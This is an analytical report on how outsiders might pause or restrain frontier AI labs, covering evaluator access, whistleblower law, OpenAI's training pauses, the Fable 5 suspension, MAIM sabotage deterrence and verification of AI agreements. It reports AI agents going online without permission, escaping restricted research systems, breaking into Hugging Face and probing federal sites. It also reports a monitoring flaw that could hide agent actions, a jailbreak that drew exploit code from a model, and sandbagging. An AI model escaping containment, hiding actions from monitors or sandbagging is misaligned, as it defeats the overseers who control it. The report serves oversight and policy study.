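In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had already tried this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

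In three weeks, the reviewers found several weaknesses that no customer could have discovered, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. Unlike in some earlier reviews, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

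An evaluator in this position can tell a lab that it is less safe than it thinks, which may be enough if managers want to know. But the evaluator can't stop a training run and may not be free to tell anyone who can. CNA adds that companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, so labs are likely to resist wider access.

Employees see more than visiting evaluators, but they can lose their jobs for speaking up. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

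Both schemes have gaps. An engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not count as safety staff under SB 53, and more general whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of law-breaking. Building a very capable model is not illegal, so an employee who reports only that the lab is close to AGI may have little protection. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists, as insiders did for the Axios story in November.

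That story put pressure on legislators. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until next year. Public hearings would let legislators question staff under oath, and sworn testimony would be better evidence than anonymous quotations.

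### Promises, investigations and lawsuits

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors may sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety controls. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing therefore gives outsiders some leverage they lack over a private company.

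An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Investigators can demand internal documents, including records about unreleased models, but often wait months to get them and take longer to act.

A judge can act faster by issuing a preliminary injunction, which stops something until trial. The person asking for one must usually show that they are likely to win and would suffer lasting harm without it. Elon Musk asked a federal judge to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and she refused in March 2025. His case was about corporate structure. Persuading a judge that an unreleased model is about to cause harm would be even harder, because most of the evidence is inside the lab.

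The attorneys general of California and Delaware bargained with OpenAI over its corporate restructuring. When they let it proceed in October 2025, OpenAI agreed that its board's safety committee could halt the release of a model. The attorneys general had this leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI, and states supervise charities through their attorneys general. They have no similar power over most other labs.

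### Chips, power and permits

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such restrictions are one of the few ways to slow a lab without access to it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Washington has loosened and tightened the rules several times, but in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecast.

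DeepSeek also shows the limits of these controls, because it trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Controls on future sales don't remove chips a lab already has. They also don't slow American labs, and may help them by holding back foreign competitors.

Local opponents of data centres can delay American labs, although they usually object to water use, noise or electricity bills rather than AGI. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. But developers often respond to a refusal by moving a project instead of abandoning it. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer went ahead with plans to build outside the city limits.

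Permits are a slow and imprecise way to control a lab. A dispute over a new site may delay a model the lab would have trained in two years, but it won't affect one already running in a finished building. When the law allows refusal only for reasons such as pollution, an official who refused a permit out of fear of AGI would also risk losing in court.

### Staff letters and protest

Employees can have more influence than the public, because a lab can't easily replace them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse the following year, though the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. At OpenAI in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. Staff could use the same pressure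 to stop a dangerous project, but in this case they used it to overrule the board that was meant to restrain the company.

Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic who want new training to stop could refuse to work on it. A few resignations would probably do a lab little harm, but if most of a training team refused, they could stop a run within days. That may no longer be true once AI can do the team's work.

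Public appeals have achieved less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab announced a pause. Hunger strikes outside Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's offices in September 2025 didn't lead to a pause either. Such campaigns may still influence legislators, but their effect is hard to separate from other causes of concern about AI.

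PauseAI, one of the main campaign groups, requires its members to be non-violent. Stop AI, a smaller group that blockades offices, expelled one of its founders in November 2025 after he assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence, and it warned the police that he might threaten AI workers. Campaigners object to violence first because it is wrong to hurt people. Violence would also discredit everyone else who wants a slowdown, and other labs would continue the work. Private sabotage has similar problems, and it could also damage the systems that keep a dangerous model contained. A lab that fears saboteurs will let fewer outsiders in.

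### OpenAI's 11-day pause

On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training went online without permission and reached a public chatbot. The model's task was to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) takes the timing from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, and about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped.

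The public heard about it on 25 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety lead, as saying that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", which means OpenAI had stopped running these models as well as training them. The company said it would resume only after it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break its own defences.

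Sources differ on when the pause began. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had misbehaved on federal websites over the summer. But a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. Both dates could be right if OpenAI stopped some of the work on 20 September and widened the pause on 25 September.

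OpenAI made the decision itself, using evidence from its own monitors. Outsiders may have influenced that decision. Legislators were calling for a slowdown, and Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, had found signs that OpenAI agents had tried to break into an Education Department website. But no authority ordered a halt, and Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

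During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided for itself that the protections were good enough to resume, while admitting that future models might find others. At METR's fastest doubling time for time horizons, 89 days, an 11-day delay is about an eighth of a doubling. The pause therefore probably did more to improve OpenAI's security than to slow progress towards AGI.

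According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed. For the previous 22 days, anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought its most advanced training was still on hold. Outsiders who bargain for a pause would therefore need a way to check that it is still in effect.

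The company's earlier two-week pause, over the summer, was also its own decision, although it had committed to such a pause in writing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal policy required a pause once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI had concluded Astra did. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company paused only reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and also slowed the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs.

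In the same month, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That conclusion may have been correct, but outsiders had no formal say in either company's choice, and a company can rewrite an internal policy whenever it likes.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

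Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. The order came from the Department of Commerce, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In its first statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

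The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the evidence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the government had reacted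 to something people could already do with products on sale. But Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and its account doesn't include the government's reasoning.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, ending a suspension that *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts at 19 days. It came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

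In this case, an outsider forced a stop within hours. The order didn't delete the model or prevent Anthropic from training another, but it may have affected work inside the lab, because foreign employees lost access too. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the government might be able to issue a similar order for an unreleased model. A lab that employs many foreign researchers would be severely disrupted, but its American staff could keep working.

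European regulators have stopped AI companies in narrower ways. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in 2023. In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts at the Irish regulator's request. That August, X agreed to stop using such posts to train its Grok models after the same regulator took it to court. The two Irish cases concerned training, but each company lost only one source of data and could continue with the rest. Meta went ahead with its plan in 2025.

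### The case against intervening

Stopping a useful system does harm even when the reason is good. During the Fable order, Mythos 5's users went at least two weeks without a tool for finding security flaws before attackers did. A longer halt could lead to deaths. If a better model would help produce a medicine that saves 10,000 people a year, delaying that medicine by three months would mean about 2,500 more deaths.

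Supporters of intervention can answer with the same arithmetic. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a delay that lowers its probability by a quarter of a percentage point also saves 2,500 lives on average. Nobody knows the real figures, and critics doubt that a pause lowers the risk at all, since the lab may resume afterwards with the same model and the same problems. That objection is weaker when the lab has something specific to repair, as OpenAI did in September. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government can usually end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

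Rivals also gain time when one lab stops. In the September interview Trump said that others wanted to slow the United States "because we're leading China by a lot". But a large lead also makes a short pause less risky. If the lead were six months, an 11-day pause would use up about 6% of it, while a one-year halt would erase it and leave the country behind. The objection is much stronger against a long halt by one country than against a brief one to fix a known fault. A rule that applied to all American labs would remove most of the advantage any of them could gain over the others by carrying on. Restraining foreign labs would take an international agreement or some other measure.

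Regulators can also be wrong, and the Fable order may be an example. They often know less than the lab, and they may act on one alarming report without checking whether older models can do the same thing. Anthropic has proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards on how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on new capability, and a government using that test might have asked for a fix instead of ordering a suspension.

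Labs make mistakes too, and they have more money at stake. OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face attack, but within weeks another model had found a way out. If regulators must wait for certainty, they will almost always act after the lab has finished training. Regulators can limit the harm from their mistakes by giving reasons for an order, setting an end date and allowing a quick appeal. The Fable order lasted less than three weeks, but according to Anthropic it came without a detailed reason, which made it harder for the company to show that the government was wrong.

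## Could rival states deter a project by threatening sabotage?

American and Chinese regulators can't inspect AI labs in each other's countries, so a government that fears a foreign AI project might consider sabotaging it, or threatening to. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

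### The case for MAIM

The argument starts from two fears that states have about superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people in nearly every field. A country with sole control of one might develop new weapons, perhaps including a way to disable nuclear forces, so quickly that no rival could resist. A country that lost control of one would endanger everyone, including its allies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider the most plausible path to such dominance to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.

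On this view, rivals could see such a project coming because frontier training needs enormous data centres and most labs' security is too weak to keep out a capable intelligence service. They could then threaten to stop it. The threats would form an escalation ladder, rising from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally hostilities that extend beyond AI. The early steps would show that the threat was serious while the other side could still back down.

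A government that expects its rivals to wreck its project before it is finished has less to gain from racing. It might prefer to slow down and accept inspections if its rivals did the same. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to discuss in advance which projects they would find intolerable, and to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that deterrence by threat of sabotage is both a prediction and a recommendation. States might behave this way even if it would be better not to, or they might fail to, even if it would make everyone safer.

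Despite the name, MAIM works quite differently from nuclear deterrence:

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks dangerous |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What keeps the balance | Neither side can disarm the other | Each side can damage the other's projects |

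Hendrycks and Khoja accept these differences, but argue that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, and compare it instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But a leader who knows their country's nuclear weapons can survive an attack can wait when a warning looks doubtful. Under MAIM, a leader who waits may lose the chance to act, so the quality of the evidence matters much more.

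### How much would a rival's lead matter?

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* doubts that the first country to build a superintelligence would dominate the rest. They put China only about six months behind the United States, with both countries progressing steadily. They say China might also steal the leading model, or protect enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments on their essay that theft fits the proposal well, because stealing a model is a way to remove a rival's lead.

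Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become decisive once AI takes over research. They quote Sam Altman on the prospect of doing ten years of research in one year, or even in a month. METR estimated a much smaller speedup at Anthropic, a doubling in pace.

Even a long lead in AGI might not let a state neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could never test the strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, vary its routines and keep its control systems off outside networks. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads might survive even an attack planned by a superintelligence.

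Mazarr raises a broader objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment when one country could seize control. Scientists would still need to validate discoveries, and factories would still need time to produce new goods.

If Fearon and Mazarr are right, states have less reason to attack. But leaders will act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection as Fearon. A government may attack because it wrongly thinks a rival could disarm it. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

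### Can a rival tell when to act?

Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's most serious weakness is that states can't watch one another well enough. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress when better methods can replace them. A breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence service can interpret it. Many labs work at many sites. And spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both this criticism and his reply.)

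Governments may also lie. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to make its AI look worse than it was, and Arnold suggests that advanced AI could help it do so. If rivals expected this, a truthful statement that a project was far from superintelligence would not reassure them.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which gives its author's views rather than the whole institute's, objects that a recursion is about the last point at which rivals could react, and that it might move too fast for them to do so.

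A lab could reach that point without any obvious change. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from 26% in August to 60% and then 95%, but a person still approved the main decisions, the research would not be "fully autonomous". A Chinese analyst would have trouble naming the month in which the research became intolerable. The analyst would also depend on figures that Anthropic chose to publish.

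Inspections would help, and supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow them. MIRI's essay points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond unless it can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to tell. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start with ordinary spying and move to formal checks later. That could plausibly solve the problem, but it makes the first years of the arrangement the most dangerous, because states would be threatening sabotage before they had reliable checks.

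They also don't think deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Countries don't shut down each other's power grids as part of normal business, but labs train models every day. A vague threat against "dangerous" training leaves a government unsure whether it must stop a rare and drastic act or give up its AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some red lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to work.

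In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lead contributor Sarah Kreps considers this period of uncertainty more dangerous than AGI itself. She argues that faster progress could make war less likely if governments could follow it through published test results and estimates of computing power. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed pushes labs to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on rivals seeing enough to follow progress, an assumption that is harder to defend when labs keep their best models internal for months.

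### Would sabotage stop the project?

An attack might fail, or it might delay the project without ending it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI's essay adds that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Its author has taken part in exercises in which teams playing the United States and China attacked each other's AI projects, and never saw the attacks halt development. The author admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game don't face the consequences of losing a data centre.

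Mazarr argues that two rival states would each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training depends on a few very large buildings, that the chip supply chain is fragile, and that protecting everything would take money and time that a country racing to build AGI could not spare. Both sides have a point. The largest sites are conspicuous, but Epoch's map of AI data centres leaves out more than half of the world's estimated capacity, so an attacker couldn't be sure what would survive.

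The attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expected that choice, China's threat of sabotage would not deter them.

Countries have used force against weapons programmes before, with mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria apparently never rebuilt its reactor, but many historians think the 1981 raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret bomb programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Iraq, Syria and China had no nuclear weapons at the time. The United States and China both have them now, so an attack by either on the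 other would be far riskier.

The UN Security Council also condemned the 1981 raid unanimously, which shows how other states may react to sabotage. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), calls a threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand superintelligence. Until then, most countries will see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

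### Would the threat make a rival hold back?

Even if sabotage would work, a rival might still race, because stopping voluntarily also means giving up the project. Rehman and colleagues argue that halting would leave a country about as badly off as being attacked would, so it has little to lose by continuing.

Whether this objection holds depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a country and trying to build it costs 10. If sabotage would succeed half the time, racing is worth 40 on average (0.5 × 100 − 10) and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat fails to deter. If sabotage would succeed 95% of the time, racing is worth −5 (0.05 × 100 − 10), so a sensible government stops.

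Deterrence theorists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the project will fail. When sabotage works only half the time, the attacker could instead threaten further harm, which is deterrence by punishment. In this example, the harm to the rival from the punishment that follows successful sabotage would have to exceed 80 to make racing a losing choice. MIRI's essay concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, and that this would make a wider war more likely.

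Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. A government that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. It may also choose safer methods if its rivals direct their threats at the riskiest ones, such as a recursion, in which AI systems autonomously develop better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a government reveals hostile intentions if it fortifies its data centres while refusing inspections.

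That last inference is doubtful, because a peaceful country might fortify its data centres too. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to take similar precautions by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. Under MAIM, rivals could see these precautions as preparation for a bid for dominance.

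Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would fear disempowerment, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the second counts only delays caused by actual attacks. It leaves out cases where the threat of sabotage is enough, which is what deterrence is supposed to achieve.

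### A decision with invented numbers

A government that has to decide whether to sabotage a rival's project can weigh four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is close to a decisive advantage, *r* the chance that sabotage works, *L* the loss avoided if it does, and *C* the cost of acting, including the risk of escalation. Acting makes sense on average only if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *r* is 0.5. Then *p* must exceed 40%, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20.

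The government initially puts the chance that the rival is close at 10%. Its intelligence service detects 80% of projects that are close but gives a false alarm for 20% of those that aren't. Of 1,000 such projects, 100 would be close, and the service would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 that aren't close. After a warning, the chance that the rival is close is therefore 80 in 260, or about 31%. The average benefit of sabotage is then 15.4, which is less than its downside of 20, so the government should hold back despite a warning from a fairly good system.

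A second, independent warning would raise *p* to 64%, which is enough to justify sabotage. But the rival keeps working while the government waits for that warning. If the delay cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 25%, *p* must exceed 80%, so sabotage is no longer justified despite the better evidence.

The result also changes if successful sabotage only delays the rival. If a delay avoids a loss of 30 rather than 100, sabotage is worth at most 15, even when the government is certain that the rival is close. Sabotage at a cost of 20 would then not be worthwhile, whatever the government learned from intelligence.

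### When fear outweighs the evidence

The figure of 100 for *L* is arbitrary, and supporters of MAIM describe the danger as a threat to a state's survival. The next table raises *L*, keeps everything else the same, and assumes a single report from the intelligence service. If the service reports no danger, the chance that the rival is close falls to 20 in 740, or about 2.7%.

| Loss avoided (*L*) | *p* must exceed | Act after a warning (31%)? | Act with no report (10%)? | Act after an all-clear (2.7%)? |
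| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40% | No | No | No |
| 200 | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| 500 | 8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At any value above 130, the government would act on a single warning. At 200, about seven in ten of its attacks would be on projects that weren't close to AGI. At 2,000, it would attack no matter what its intelligence service reported.

This is dangerous because nobody can measure *L*. An official who wants an attack can describe the consequences of inaction in more frightening terms, without finding better evidence that the rival is close. Fear of missing a warning had a similar effect before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *L* also differs between countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

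A careful government would also raise its estimate of *C*. If an attack carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war with a loss of 2,000, that adds 100 to the original *C* of 20. With *L* at 2,000, *p* must then exceed 12%, so the government would act after a warning but not without one. The decision depends on the ratio between two enormous losses, and leaders would have to estimate both during a crisis.

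Arnold describes a spiral in which each country expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. This can happen even if neither country is near superintelligence. Mazarr, who with his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", adds that a country that finished its superintelligence before an attack came might be able to prevent the attack. That gives it a reason to work faster and more secretly.

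Mistakes about who carried out an attack could have the same effect. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who did it. But a victim that can't identify the attacker may blame the wrong party. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took several days to discover that its agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese lab instead, Beijing might have spent those days preparing a response to what looked like American sabotage.

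### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller groups the ways to avert attacks on AGI projects into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. In the example, protecting data centres lowers *r*, and threatening to retaliate raises *C*. Reassurance can lower *p*, if a country lets rivals see that it isn't close, or *L*, if it agrees to share the technology. Starting from an *L* of 200, halving *r*, doubling *C* or halving *L* would each bring the required probability back to 40%, so a single warning would no longer be enough.

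These measures can conflict. A country that hides its data centres to protect them also makes it harder for rivals to see that it isn't close to AGI. Wildeford and Delaney describe a version in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, protect its AI projects and obscure their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. The secrecy would make false alarms more likely, and the promise of massive retaliation would make each one more dangerous.

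Mazarr prefers to combine protection with reassurance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States also invest in intelligence, keep up in AI and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He admits that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work. His plan does little about a rival that loses control of its own system, since better defences at home might not contain a superintelligence that had escaped abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that MAIM at least tries to stop such a project before the rival loses control.

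### Has any state adopted MAIM?

MIRI asked in an April 2025 essay why, apart from export controls, there were no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Like MAIM, export controls are meant to slow a rival. But they withhold future chips rather than damage an existing project, and the United States imposed them without waiting for China to cross an agreed line.

Mazarr, writing in early 2026, found that neither the United States nor China seemed to think in MAIM's terms. American officials and AI leaders assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. According to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and cared as much about putting AI to use as about having the strongest model. A government with those beliefs would assign a low value to *p*, *L* or both, and would have little reason to attack.

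His assessment predates the Hugging Face attack, METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's advances in mathematics, so it can't show what either government believed by late 2026. Public silence doesn't settle the question either. As Hendrycks and Khoja note, intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, and they could do both without any new doctrine. But a threat can deter only rivals who know about it, so a government that had adopted MAIM as a deterrent would need to tell them, at least in private, what kind of project it would not allow.

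## Could an international agreement make projects visible and stoppable?

Rival governments would have less reason to threaten sabotage if they could agree on limits and check that everyone kept to them. Without an agreement, they can only watch each other from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to do this: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These can reveal a large data centre but little about what its chips are doing.

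Under an agreement, states could declare their sites and admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories and AI companies. They could also require chips to report their location. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that one state can't reliably learn from outside what another is computing. The inspected state therefore has to help prove that it is complying.

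A duty to declare sites would also make outside evidence easier to interpret. Today, an unknown data centre in a satellite image doesn't prove wrongdoing. If states had promised to declare every large site, an undeclared one would be a violation, whatever its owner used it for.

### Checking a declared data centre

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared computing. Inspectors would have to check that operators report their declared computing truthfully and that the models meet the agreed rules. They would also have to rule out undeclared computing, both at known sites and at undeclared sites elsewhere.

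Suppose two states ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one declares a data centre with 50,000 H100-class chips. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras so nobody can move them unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if the host allowed them (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

The operator then accounts for how it used the chips, which provide 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. At the speed and efficiency assumed for Abilene, a banned run would need about 40 million. The operator's account might look like this:

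| Use | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 70 million |
| Permitted training and experiments | 25 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 8 million |
| Unexplained | 5 million |

The unexplained hours are an eighth of what a banned run needs, so the site has followed the rule if the other entries are true. Inspectors would still have to add up unexplained hours across sites and over time, because eight such gaps would be enough for a banned run.

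Inspectors also have to check that the entries are accurate. To hide a banned run, this operator would need to mislabel another 35 million hours, about a third of everything it declared. Inspectors could pick ten stretches of declared work at random and re-run part of each to see whether they get the recorded result. If a third of the work were mislabelled, the chance that all ten stretches were correctly labelled would be under 2%. Power meters could show whether machines listed as idle had been busy.

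This calculation assumes that a re-run exposes every false entry. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to detect code and data designed to fool such a test.

Re-running a lab's work also requires its code and model weights, which no lab would want to give a rival's inspectors. The proposals therefore rely on a separate data centre that both states have vetted. The comparison would be run there, and the inspectors would learn only whether the records matched. States would have to build this facility first, and each would need to be sure the other had not tampered with it.

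Scher and Thiergart suggest a check that doesn't involve reading any code. An operator could connect 128 chips to one another at high speed but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still serve customers, because a chatbot's answer is a small amount of text, but it would be of little use in a large training run, where chips constantly exchange large updates. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

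None of these checks shows what a model can do. To learn that, inspectors have to test the model and know that it is the one the lab trained or uses. A secure area on the chip could run the test without showing the weights to the inspectors or the questions to the lab. But current chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined state, and test scores can be hard to interpret. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, among the open problems.

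### Looking for a site that nobody declared

An undeclared data centre would violate the agreement, but even many searches that find nothing wouldn't prove that none exists. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where they had checked only the material that the government declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors a similar right to visit suspicious sites.

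Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into finding secret buildings. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later ask its owner to account for it. Searching for buildings is less reliable, partly because many small sites could train one model together.

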